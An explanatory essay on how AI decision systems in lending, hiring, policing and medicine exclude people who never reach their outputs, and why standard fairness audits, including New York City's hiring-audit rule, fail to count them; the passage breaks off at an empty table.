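# Finding harms to people who never appear in an AI system's outputs

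## At what points can people drop out before an AI system's output?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a medical test or a benefit. Researchers who study the fairness of these systems mostly ask whether they assess some groups worse than others. But a system can also harm people it never assesses. It may have no data on them, or they may never hear of what it distributes. An audit that starts from the system's outputs will miss these people. In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, the economist Catherine Tucker (2025) uses the term "algorithmic exclusion" for one part of this problem, the failure or harm that arises because a system has too little data on a person to return an output.

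Ruth is an invented but ordinary example of someone who drops out before an AI system's output. She cleans offices in an American city, rents her flat and needs $500 to repair her car. She has paid her rent on time for nine years and would repay a loan. The nearest lender predicts repayment with a model that takes its inputs from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing histories and sells them to lenders. The lender checks the model's predictions against the repayments of past customers. Ruth is not among those customers, and she could have dropped out at any of four points.

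### No record, a thin record, no application, no outcome

The bureau may have no record of Ruth. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, call such adults "credit invisible" and estimate that they made up 2.7 percent of American adults in 2020. Their estimate includes people whose files contain only inquiries, the records left when lenders look someone up, because inquiries show no history of using credit. Ruth's nine years of rent do not help either because, as Tucker points out, American credit scores have traditionally included mortgage payments but not rent. Some services report rent to the bureaus, but in the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), only 9 percent of renters said that they or their landlord used one.

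The bureau may instead have a record that is too thin or too out of date to score. The credit-scoring company FICO requires at least one account with a report in the past six months and one account at least six months old, according to the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025). If Ruth opened her first credit card in June and applies for the loan in September, her account is too new. If she paid off a car loan in 2019 and has borrowed nothing since, she has no recent report. Kambara and Luce call these files "insufficient" and "stale", respectively. They write "unscored" rather than "unscorable" because each scoring model has its own minimum, so another model might score the same file.

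A record can also be thin because the bureau has split it, leaving part of Ruth's history in a fragment that it never matched to her main file. Matching needs a stable key, such as a name or phone number, and poorer people change these more often than the software allows for. Fairness statistics usually assume that each record corresponds to one person. According to *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), this assumption is so common that researchers rarely state it.

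Ruth may have a good score and still never apply, because lenders choose whom to send offers to and people choose whether to answer. Epidemiological surveys have the same two steps, and *Studies of prevalence* locates selection bias in who is invited and in who then agrees to take part. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) warn in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a model can satisfy fairness criteria among applicants even though the process that made them applicants was unfair. An employer's reputation alone can cause this. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a firm where women know not to apply. Its hires may closely match its applicants, but only because its past discrimination has already shaped who applies.

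The Federal Reserve's survey gives some idea of the scale. In it, 67 percent of adults had applied for no credit in the past year. Of these, 11 percent had wanted credit, and 59 percent of that smaller group didn't apply because they thought a lender might refuse them. That is about 4 percent of all adults (0.67 × 0.11 × 0.59 = 0.043). Of the 33 percent who did apply, 26 percent were refused, or about 9 percent of all adults (0.33 × 0.26 = 0.086). So for every two people a lender turned down, roughly one more wanted credit but applied for none all year because they thought they might be refused.

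The 4 percent is probably low, since it omits anyone who applied for one kind of credit and gave up on another. Among people who did apply for something, 19 percent had put off another application for fear of refusal, which adds another 6 percent of adults. Fortune (2025) reported that a separate survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the share of "discouraged borrowers", who needed credit but did not apply because they expected a refusal, at 8.5 percent, the highest since the series began in 2013. None of these figures measures how many of the discouraged could have repaid.

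Finally, suppose that Ruth applies and the lender refuses her. The lender now knows that she exists, but nobody will learn whether she would have repaid. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because outcomes are recorded only for people whom an earlier decision let through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through the standard example, bail. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. The same paper cites findings that testing lending models on approved applicants misstates both their accuracy and their fairness for all applicants. The equivalent in medicine is verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. Estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong when disease status is known only for patients whom doctors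 chose for a definitive examination.

Missing outcomes are harder to recover in lending than in medicine. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never occur. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, and an auditor with a budget can test her. But when an applicant never got a loan, there is no repayment outcome to observe unless somebody lends her the money.

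### Target population, coverage and selection

Three terms from survey research help measure who drops out. The *target population* is everyone whom a system should serve or whose life its use affects, whether or not they are in its data. *Coverage* is the share of that population, or of one group in it, that a dataset or system includes. The glossary in the *Web material accompanying The International Handbook of Survey Methodology* defines it for surveys as the percentage of the population of interest that is in the sampling frame, the list from which the surveyor draws names. *Selection* is any process, deliberate or not, that determines who enters the data, applies, gets a score or has an outcome on file. Examples include FICO's six-month rule and Ruth's guess that the lender will say no.

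Suppose 10,000 adults in Ruth's city need a small loan this year and could repay it, and the lender takes applications only from people with a score. The figures below are invented.

| | Renters | Coverage of renters | Owners | Coverage of owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 4,000 | 100% | 6,000 | 100% |
| Have a credit record | 3,600 | 90% | 5,900 | 98% |
| Have a score | 3,000 | 75% | 5,500 | 92% |
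| Apply | 2,400 | 60% | 5,000 | 83% |
| Get the loan, so repayment is on file | 1,800 | 45% | 3,750 | 63% |

Each percentage is a share of the whole target population, so coverage depends on the dataset. The application file covers 60 percent of renters and the repayment file covers 45 percent. The loss at each step is modest, with 90, 83, 80 and 75 percent of renters remaining from one row to the next, but the losses multiply, and more than half of renters are gone by the end, compared with a little over a third of owners. A systematic difference in coverage between groups is called *disparate coverage*.

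An auditor who takes the 7,400 applicants as the target population in the first row will find that the application file covers everybody, because that definition already excludes Ruth. *The Fragility of Fairness* uses the term "reference population" for the people on whom a system would ideally be evaluated. It says this should at least be the population on which the model is deployed, rather than the one on which it was trained. Even that minimum is too narrow for a lender, which deploys the model only on people who apply.

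Computer scientists also use the word "coverage" in a different sense. *Coverage-based Data-centric Approaches for Responsible and Trustworthy AI* (Shahbazi, Erfanian and Asudeh, 2024) defines a dataset as covering a person if it holds more than a threshold number of entries similar to hers. By that definition, a dataset full of other office cleaners covers Ruth even though she is not in it. The definition suits questions about training data, but Ruth's difficulty may lie elsewhere.

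### Training data and data at the moment of decision

Tucker stresses that a predictive system of this kind works in two steps. Its developers first train a model on past cases, and the model then needs Ruth's own data to produce a score for her. If the training set held few people like her, the model will still score her, though perhaps inaccurately. It may produce no score at all if her own data are missing when the decision is made. Tucker compares this to satellite navigation in a tunnel, where the device cannot locate the car without a signal, even if its map is flawless.

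The two faults need different fixes. Adding ten thousand renters to the training data would improve predictions for renters who have files but wouldn't help a renter who has none. The lender also can't always fill the gap with a statistical guess (imputation), because a guess has to start from something known about the person, and Tucker writes that for many of the excluded "there is no row in the dataset".

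The same distinction separates exclusion from bad treatment. A wrong refusal is bad treatment, but Ruth can contest it and an auditor can count it. If the system returned nothing, or she never applied, there is no decision to examine. Refusal can also lead to exclusion later. Mitchell and colleagues note that judges may never have released a defendant with certain combinations of characteristics, which leaves a model no outcomes to learn from. Similarly, if the lender has always refused people with Ruth's pattern of income, its next model will have no repayment data from anyone like her to correct the mistake.

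### When is absence a harm?

Most people missing from a lender's data have lost nothing, because they do not want a loan. Telling harm from mere absence requires a comparison. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues (2022) build on what they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account. Under this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. They extend it to allow comparison with any stated default action or policy. Applying the test to exclusion means comparing the person's situation with what it would have been if the system had covered her.

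If Ruth borrowed $500 at 36 percent a year and repaid it in three monthly instalments, she would pay about $30 in interest, by the Federal Reserve's figures. Without that loan she may go to a payday lender, as the Federal Reserve's *Credit* (2026) says people with no credit history sometimes do. Payday loans cost nearly 400 percent a year, or about $77 for two weeks on $500. If she renews twice before she can repay, she pays about $230, so exclusion has cost her $200, assuming the cheaper lender would have approved her. With a 60 percent chance of approval, her expected loss is $120, and if that lender would have refused her anyway, she lost nothing by being excluded.

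Some philosophers think this test finds harm too easily. In *Harm*, Hanna describes an example by Ben Bradley in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them for himself. Robin is worse off than if Batman had given him the clubs, yet it seems odd to say that Batman has harmed him. Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, ranks such cases among the most serious challenges to the account. Feit (2017), in *Harming by Failing to Benefit*, argues that they are real harms, of a preventive kind.

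The objection has some force when a lender owes Ruth nothing. It has much less if, before the model was introduced, a branch loan officer would have looked at her rent receipts, because then the change of system took something away from her. It has little force when the system distributes a public benefit she has a right to. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers et al., 2022) uses a definition close to one that specifies both the event and what might have happened instead. An auditor can do the same without settling the philosophical question, by reporting the loss together with the alternative used to measure it.

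Tucker, who wants legislators to name exclusion alongside bias in AI laws, makes an exception for systems that exist to act against the people they identify. Her two examples are a Palantir case-management system that helps US immigration enforcement detect undocumented people, and a 2025 effort by the Department of Government Efficiency to find households in public housing with an undocumented member and exclude the entire household. Anyone such a system misses is better off, so the comparison test also finds no harm in being missed.

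Tucker's other exception is for people who deliberately leave no data, for instance by avoiding credit cards and smartphones. This exception rests on respect for their choice and doesn't follow from the test, since they may well lose money by acting on their principles. But it is hard to tell from an empty record what someone chose. Tucker lists survivors of domestic violence who use aliases among the people her proposal would help, yet they too may have broken their data trail on purpose. They did so to hide from an abuser, not because they agreed to go without credit. Discouraged borrowers also "chose" not to apply, in the wording of the Federal Reserve's question. An auditor who treated every voluntary gap as consent would wrongly exclude both groups.

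Inclusion on bad terms can be worse than exclusion. If the lender extended its model to Ruth and offered her the $500 at payday rates, its coverage would rise but she would be no better off. The public-housing case is worse because having any record there is dangerous. Collecting more data about people who have reason to fear its holders can expose them to new harm, even when the collectors want a fairer system. A higher coverage figure is therefore not an improvement by itself, and the comparison has to use the terms on which the system would actually have included the person.

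### Who is missing, how many, and what they lost

An audit for exclusion has to establish those three things, and the difficulty of each depends on where people dropped out. For the first, MIT Sloan's account of Tucker's work recommends comparing the population that a system should serve with the people in its data and its outputs. Sometimes the operator can do part of this alone. Tucker observes that software can detect when a required input is missing at the moment of prediction, so a lender could count the applicants it failed to score. The lender also has the names of everyone it refused, but it doesn't know what happened to them afterward, so it cannot tell how much the refusals harmed them. But if Ruth read the leaflet, assumed that the answer would be no and threw it away, the lender has no event to log, and an auditor will have to look for her outside its systems.

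## Why can a system pass a fairness test while leaving a group out?

Most fairness tests use the lender's own records, which don't show Ruth's discarded leaflet. The usual tests are *outcome-based fairness metrics*, which compare decisions or error rates between groups of people the system has processed. These rates are fractions whose denominators count only those people, so a lender that treats them alike will pass, however many others the system never processed.

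### What each metric divides by

*Selection-rate parity* requires a system to select the same share of every group. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, uses the more common name, demographic parity, and measures departures from it by subtracting the lowest group's rate of favourable predictions from the highest group's. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. A ratio of 1.0 means parity, and American employment regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Both measures calculate a group's selection rate using only the people who applied or whom the system scored as the denominator.

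*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, applies only to people who should get a favorable decision. In lending, it requires the model to approve the same share of creditworthy people in every group. But a lender knows whether someone was creditworthy only if it lent them money, so in practice this share is calculated only among past borrowers who repaid. A stricter version, *equalized odds*, also requires the model to approve the same share of people who would default in every group.

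Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people who want a loan and qualify for one. In the first group 800 apply, and in the second 400 do. The lender scores all the applicants and approves half of those in each group, which makes 400 loans to the first group and 200 to the second. The selection rate among applicants is 50 percent in both groups, so the impact ratio is 1.0. Since every applicant is qualified, the lender also satisfies equal opportunity. Dividing the same loans by all the qualified people in each group, including those who didn't apply, gives rates of 40 percent for the first group and 20 percent for the second, and a ratio of 0.5.

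A group's rate of benefit is a product of three shares:

benefit rate = share who apply × share of applicants scored × share of scored applicants approved

For the first group this is 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.4, and for the second 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2. The middle term falls below 1 when some applicants have files too thin to score. Suppose the lender can score only 300 of the second group's 400 applicants and approves 150 of them. The impact ratio can now take three values, depending on whom the auditor counts.

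| Approved, as a share of | First group | Second group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People scored | 400 of 800 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 1.0 |
| Applicants | 400 of 800 (50%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 0.75 |
| Qualified people | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 0.375 |

An auditor who works from the scores alone measures only the last of the three shares. A lender that tries to make up for the other two can even fail the test. In the original example, the lender could equalise the benefit at 40 percent by approving all 400 applicants from the second group and still only half of the applicants from the first. Its impact ratio among applicants would then fall from 1.0 to 0.5, and the first group would appear to be the one harmed. The lender could close the same gap and still pass the test by getting more of the second group to apply, but it would have no reason to try this from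 the test result alone.

The 1,000 in the bottom row is the hard number to get because no lender has a list of the qualified people who did not apply.

### Residual unfairness

In these examples, the lender judged its applicants even-handedly. Missing people can also make the test of even-handedness unreliable, because equal opportunity relies on selective labels. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied the unfairness that remains in the target population after a developer has made a model fair on the selected data, which they call *residual unfairness*.

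An old policy, such as a lender's past approvals or a police force's choice of whom to stop, determines who enters the data. A developer trains a model on those people and gives each group its own cut-off score, chosen so that deserving people in every group pass at the same rate. The model is then used on a wider population that includes the kinds of people the old policy kept out.

Suppose, for example, that 100 creditworthy owners and 100 creditworthy renters applied for loans. The lender approved all the owners, but only 40 of the 50 renters with high scores and 10 of the 50 with low scores. Its file of people who repaid therefore holds 100 owners and 50 renters. The developer sets the cut-offs so that 80 percent of each group on file would pass, which means the top 80 owners and the 40 high-scoring renters. The model satisfies equal opportunity exactly on the file, but among all the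 creditworthy applicants it approves 80 of the 100 owners and only 50 of the 100 renters.

Kallus and Zhou attribute the gap to what they call *disparate benefit of the doubt*. The old policy lent to owners with poor scores but to few renters with similar scores. The renters on file are therefore unusually strong, and a cut-off that passes 80 percent of them is too strict for creditworthy renters in general.

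For each group, their formula takes the share of creditworthy people on file whom the model wrongly refuses and subtracts the same share in the target population. This gives 20 − 20 = 0 for owners and 20 − 50 = −30 for renters. The leftover gap is the difference between these results, 30 points, which equals the gap between 80 and 50 percent.

Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, the leftover unfairness falls on the same group the old policy disadvantaged. The strongest condition requires the old policy to have favoured low scorers in one group and high scorers in the other. They accept that this may rarely hold, since a lender that cares about repayment prefers high scorers in every group. Their weaker condition is more believable because it requires only that the lender screened one group more severely than the other, across the range of cut-offs the developer might choose.

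An auditor can't always guess which group will lose, though. Kallus and Zhou took data on credit-card customers and hid part of it to imitate a filter. When they hid the 10% of customers with the lowest incomes, models adjusted for fairness on the rest disadvantaged the younger half, over a range of cut-offs. When they hid the 10% with the lowest income *per dependent*, the disadvantage moved to the older half. Older customers tended to have larger households as well as higher incomes, so these similar filters affected the two age groups differently.

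The problem would disappear if the lender chose renters by lot, approving one in two whatever their scores. Its file would then hold 25 high scorers and 25 low scorers, the same mix as among all creditworthy renters, so any error rate measured on file would also be right for the rest. Kallus and Zhou prove more generally that if inclusion depends on group membership alone, the gap on file equals the gap in the target population. They expect this to be rare because exclusion usually depends on things that go along with group membership, such as where someone lives.

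Even if the 400 applicants in the first example were a random draw from their group, the group would still get half as many loans. A test of equal opportunity on those applicants would give the right answer for all 1,000 members, but it would not change the number of loans.

### Reweighting and the missing-at-random assumption

When the filter did depend on other characteristics, an auditor can try to undo it by counting some people on file more than once. Survey statisticians have used this method, called *reweighting*, since the 1950s. The lender knows from its old applications that it approved 80 percent of high-scoring renters and 20 percent of low-scoring ones. Each high scorer on file stands for 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 people, and each low scorer for 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The 40 renters who pass the model's cut-off count as 50 people, and the 10 who fail it also count as 50. The weighted pass rate is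 50 percent, which is the true figure.

That calculation assumes that the lender approved *creditworthy* low-scoring renters at the same 20 percent rate as *all* low-scoring renters, because the lender can't pick out the creditworthy ones. The assumption is legitimate if the data are *missing at random*, which means that among people alike in the recorded characteristics, being missing is unrelated to the outcome. Kallus and Zhou consider this reasonable when whoever made the old decisions had only the recorded characteristics to go on.

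Often they had more. Imagine that loan officers met the applicants and were good at spotting sound borrowers, so that the 10 low scorers they approved were 10 out of only 25 who would have repaid. Reweighting still gives 50 percent, but the true pass rate is 50 out of 75, or 67 percent, and the auditor has overstated the unfairness. Kallus and Zhou mention another violation, which can push the error the other way: applicants with better offers elsewhere may drop out, and they may also be the likeliest to repay. The lender's file can't settle which story is true, because the answer lies in the outcomes it lacks. (How the people whom a lender turned away would have fared is a problem in its own right, and a later section takes it up.)

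If the lender had never approved a low-scoring renter, reweighting could not bring that half of the group back, because the data would contain nobody to reweight. Weights that come from an application file also restore only the people who applied. To reach Ruth, an auditor would need a separate dataset that covers the whole target population and records the same characteristics, though not necessarily the outcomes. Kallus and Zhou say such data exist only "in rare situations".

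LinkedIn's experience suggests how hard the method is to use at scale. About 6 percent of its American members have told the company their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe trying to correct for who had chosen to answer, using propensity scores, which estimate each person's chance of being in the sample. The corrected figures gave the right direction of bias, but the team had trouble estimating its size. The team gave up the approach, which would also have required recalibrating the scores for every AI system it tested.

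### The stop-and-frisk study

Kallus and Zhou tested their theory on police records. Under the Stop, Question and Frisk programme, New York police officers stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90 percent of stops produced no evidence of a crime. The records include only people the officers stopped. The researchers trained a model on stops for suspected weapon possession to predict whether a search would find a weapon. No police force used the model, but the researchers supposed that police would use it to choose whom to stop and search.

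They then adjusted the model in two ways. The equal-opportunity version wrongly targets the same share of innocent people in every racial group. The equalized-odds version also misses the same share of people who carry weapons. Both versions met these criteria in the stop data. Kallus and Zhou next reweighted the stops to match the city's population and recalculated the share of innocent people each version would wrongly target.

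| | Equal opportunity: stop data | Equal opportunity: city (estimate) | Equalized odds: stop data | Equalized odds: city (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |

An auditor with only the stop data would have certified both versions as fair. Across the city, the first version would target innocent white Hispanic people at nearly twice the rate of innocent white people. The equalized-odds version would also miss weapon carriers at unequal rates. It misses 20 percent of them in every group in the stop data, but citywide it would miss an estimated 22 percent of white carriers and 12 percent of white Hispanic carriers.

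The reliability of the city figures depends on the weights. Kallus and Zhou took the racial make-up of each police precinct from the Census Bureau's 2010 American Community Survey. They weighted each stop by its race and precinct group's share of residents relative to that group's share of stops, and capped the weights at 10. This assumes that the data are missing at random and that, within each race and precinct, everything else on the stop form has the same distribution among residents as among people the police stopped.

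That last assumption is unlikely to be literally true. Officers justified each stop by ticking reasons for suspicion from a list of 30 on the form, and the average resident of the same precinct presumably gave them fewer reasons. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can be fair across stops and unfair across the city's neighbourhoods, but weaker evidence of the exact risk to an innocent New Yorker.

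### When badly served users leave

Many systems lose the people they serve badly, which raises their average score. Suppose a speech recogniser has 800 users with a common accent, for whom it is right 90 percent of the time, and 200 with a rarer accent, for whom it is right 70 percent of the time. Its average accuracy is 86 percent. Each year half of the second group stops using it, and nobody else leaves. After two years 50 of them remain and the average is 88.8 percent, although the recogniser has not improved for anyone. If retraining on the remaining users then cuts the second group's accuracy to 60 percent, the average is still 88.2 percent.

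*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) showed that a feedback loop can make an initially fair model unfair. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error, so a small group has little influence on the result and tends to get worse service. Some of the group's members leave, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and the next model serves them even less well.

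The paper proposed training for the worst case among all populations close to the observed one, instead of for the average. This protects a minority even if the developer doesn't know who belongs to it, and it raised minority users' satisfaction in a test of text autocompletion. But the method gives more weight to people still in the data, so it can't help a group that has already left.

In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), Zhang and colleagues modelled users who arrive and leave depending on how well a system treats them. Even when the system met common fairness criteria, some groups could shrink until none of their members remained in the data. The researchers concluded that whoever chooses a fairness criterion has to consider how it will affect who stays.

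A comparison between groups would reveal the recogniser's 20-point gap in accuracy only while the smaller group remains in the comparison. Auditors commonly set a minimum group size, because an accuracy rate from a dozen people is mostly noise. Tomar's benchmark compares only groups with at least 25 people in the test data. If the smaller group keeps halving, from 50 to 25 to 12, it falls below that minimum in the fourth year. The audit then no longer includes the gap, so its result looks best when the group has almost disappeared.

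### Whom New York's hiring audits count

New York City has put the impact ratio into law. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require companies to commission and publish such audits of commercial products. The city agency in charge, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), set out how to calculate the ratio in a rule that took effect in July 2023.

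According to NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an auditor calculates the share of applicants or candidates for promotion in each category whom the tool moved forward. The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each category that scored above the sample median.

The rule counts people as candidates only once they have applied for a specific position and supplied the required information in the employer's required format. The impact ratio therefore excludes anyone who never saw the advertisement, abandoned the form or didn't apply because they expected a rejection. In the example of 800 and 400 applicants, the employer would publish an impact ratio of 1.0 and comply with the law.

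An auditor could calculate selection rates very precisely from a large applicant pool and still learn nothing about who had not applied. For example, the DCWP's web page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), includes a comment from the hospital group NYU Langone Health, which had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one fiscal year.

The ratio also excludes some people who did apply. In the DCWP's worked example, the auditor calculates ratios by sex for 2,571 applicants and leaves out another 250, or 9 percent of everyone the tool assessed, because their sex or race is unknown. The published summary must state how many people were left out, but it does not include how many of them the tool selected.

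The auditor may also leave any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data out of the impact ratios. In the same worked example, Native American women have the lowest ratio, 0.789. They are only 17 of the 2,571 applicants, or 0.7 percent, so an auditor could omit their ratio, though the summary would have to give the reason, the number of applicants in the group and their selection rate. The tool selected seven of them, and if it had selected one more, their ratio would have been about 0.90. With so few people, we can't conclude much from either figure.

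The audit can also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer may rely on the combined result if it contributed its own data. A company that drives away one group's applicants could then publish ratios that mostly describe other companies' applicants.

Still, employers have to publish the number of applicants in each category as well as the ratios. A reader who found 800 applicants from one group and 400 from another could compare these numbers with an outside estimate of how many qualified people are in each group, but the law doesn't require anyone to do so.

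Even the law's existing requirements have been weakly enforced. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The DCWP also relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Better call routing would help rejected candidates, but not people who never applied.

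The DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it now has a new commissioner, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use and to expect more aggressive investigations. Tougher enforcement should catch employers that skip the audit or do it badly, but even a perfect audit calculates rates only among applicants, so it leaves out people who never applied.

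### A measurement that left out countries and states

LinkedIn's fairness team had the same problem with a deployed system. Few members had stated their race, so Osoba and colleagues adopted a method that estimates it from surname and location, using US census tables. This makes the method unsuitable for members outside the United States. The team also had to exclude residents of some states because of local privacy laws.

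The team tested a recommendation model on the remaining members. They scored each list of recommendations by how close the most relevant items were to the top, then compared the average scores of six racial and ethnic groups. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped, so the result officially counted as low bias. But all six groups scored below 80 percent of the average for the full test dataset. The team concluded that the people in the fairness test differed from the system's users as a whole, most likely because of the geographic exclusions.

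If every measured group is below the overall average, the people left out must on average be above it. So here the excluded members as a whole probably got better recommendations than the members in the test. Osoba and colleagues argue that the comparison is still valid for the people it included, and they leave the effect of the exclusions to future work. Until someone measures that effect, a badly served minority in an excluded state could go unnoticed, because its members count toward the overall average but not toward any of the six group scores.

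## What happens to people for whom the system returns no answer?

Suppose Ruth does apply for the loan, and the lender's software finds too little in her file to produce a score. It returns an empty field rather than a refusal, and what happens next depends on how the lender handles empty fields. A loan officer may ask for her rent receipts, or the application may sit in a queue until it expires.

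In *Algorithmic exclusion*, Tucker (2023) expresses the earlier distinction between training data and a person's own data using the usual equation for a prediction, Y = Xβ + ε. Y is what the lender wants to predict, X is the applicant's own data, β is the set of weights that developers estimated from other people's data, and ε is the error. Exclusion happens when data are missing from X, whereas bias is usually a fault in β. Publishing the code would not reveal whose data are missing. Auditors rarely look for missing data either. Tucker cites a 2022 framework for auditing AI in which only one of twelve components concerns input data, and that component covers whether the data are representative.

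A missing answer can also leave a harmful default in place. Tucker describes a study in which she and Anja Lambrecht bought Google search advertisements for 865 combinations of first and last names, each common mainly among Black or mainly among white Americans. Google's software shows a new advertisement freely until it has enough reactions to evaluate it. Distinctively Black names are rarer, so reactions took longer to accumulate and the advertisements stayed up longer. Earlier research had found that people who searched for such names were more likely to see advertisements offering criminal records.

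### Can a log count the missing answers?

Tucker argues that exclusion is easier to audit than bias. To find bias, an auditor must look for patterns in the outputs, often using data on race or sex that firms are reluctant to collect, but a missing input is "a measurable and auditable event" that software can log. Burnham describes Tucker's proposal in *How algorithmic data deserts exclude consumers*, but writes that exclusion can be harder to detect than bias, because an excluded person may never receive a score that anyone could challenge.

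People who apply but receive no score are different from people who never apply. In the earlier example, a log would include the second group's 100 unscored applicants, whom an auditor could count in an afternoon, but not the 600 qualified people who never applied. A lender can also unintentionally avoid logging failures. If it buys a mailing list of people with scores above 650, it never requests a score for anyone who lacks one, so it has no failed requests to log.

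An auditor with the log still needs data on race or sex. Without that data, the auditor can count all the failures but cannot tell whether they mostly affect one group. People with empty files are also the most likely to be missing this information.

### Whom data brokers cannot profile

Data brokers collect personal information from many sources and sell it. Researchers can measure brokers' coverage by giving them a list of people and counting how many they return no data for. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) did this with cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser. According to Tucker, the researchers recruited 35,000 members of a survey panel and asked brokers for each person's age and gender. Of the 14 brokers in her table, the one with the most predictions had 14,342 and the one with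 the fewest had 346. Half had fewer than 550, or under 2 percent of the panel. Brokers sometimes returned nothing because they failed to match a cookie to a person they had data on, so the figures understate how many of the panel members they had data on.

In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) used five field tests involving 15 data brokers to study who was missing from the brokers' data. People with higher incomes or homes in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and their profiles were more likely to be accurate. Occupation, race, gender and household arrangements often mattered too, though the pattern varied by country and between online and offline data. The researchers link the differences to how much time people spend online and how many devices they own. Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy but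 helped explain who had a profile. A company that changes brokers may therefore change whom it misses without getting more accurate data on the people it finds.

In *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker’s Coverage*, three of the same researchers (Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński) measured the size of such gaps at Experian, a large American broker. They drew 8,930 registered voters from each of four ethnic groups in North Carolina, with the same mix of ages in each group. They uploaded the voters' names and addresses to a service that Experian ran for marketers until April 2021 and paid about $518 for everyone's age. The state's voter file already held the true ages, so they could check whether Experian found each person and whether it had the right age to within a year.

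| Voters | No match | Matched, wrong age | Matched, right age |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18% | 17% | 64% |
| Black | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| Asian | 22% | 23% | 55% |
| Hispanic (any race) | 27% | 23% | 51% |

If a lender used these ages in a model, its log would record a missing input for 27 percent of the Hispanic voters. Another 23 percent would get a score based on the wrong age, and the log would contain no sign of the error.

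Experian had the right age for 67 percent of white voters in the postcodes with the least poverty and 45 percent of Hispanic voters in the postcodes with the most. Most of that 22-point gap seems to be associated with ethnicity. Kaplan and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the factors, and estimated a 40 percent risk of a missing or wrong record for a white man of average age in a postcode with average poverty. The risk is about 42 percent if the postcode's poverty rate is 7.3 percentage points higher, and 55 percent if the man is Hispanic instead. The paper reports the second increase as 82.6 percent, but that is the increase in the odds, and the risk itself rises by a little over a third. However, a postcode's poverty rate is a rough measure of a household's income, so the effect of being poor could well be larger.

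The study covers only registered voters. Kaplan and colleagues note that poorer people are less likely to register, so the sample probably leaves out many of the people Experian would find hardest to match. Experian must keep its marketing database separate from the one it uses for credit decisions, but that rule does not cover identity checks. The researchers think it reasonable to suspect that Experian's identity service uses the same data as the service they tested.

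A failed identity check can cost someone more than a loan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a vaccination site in New York used Experian to confirm who people were, and some could not get vaccinated because the check failed. (Fingerprint checks can do the same to people collecting food rations.)

### When the system declines to answer

In these cases the data were missing. Developers also build systems that reject data they receive if the quality is poor or the model's confidence is low. This is sensible for a medical system, since a wrong diagnosis can be worse than none, but the patient still needs an answer from somewhere else.

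Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed this in Thailand and reported it in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Nurses at 11 clinics photographed the eyes of patients with diabetes, and the system checked the images for damage that can lead to blindness. Its image quality standards were strict, and in the first six months it rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images as ungradable. Many clinics could not darken the room enough for a sharp photograph. The protocol then sent the patient to a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long trip and a day off work, and nurses resented this when they thought the image was readable. The software is old, so its rejection rate is weak evidence about current systems. But an accuracy figure based only on the images it graded would have left out these referrals.

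A model can also *abstain*, or withhold its answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Abstaining raises accuracy on the remaining cases if the model's answers would have been wrong more often on the cases it drops than on the ones it keeps. Suppose a system screens 1,000 patients from each of two groups, first giving an answer for every patient and then only when its confidence meets the threshold.

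| | First group | Second group | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
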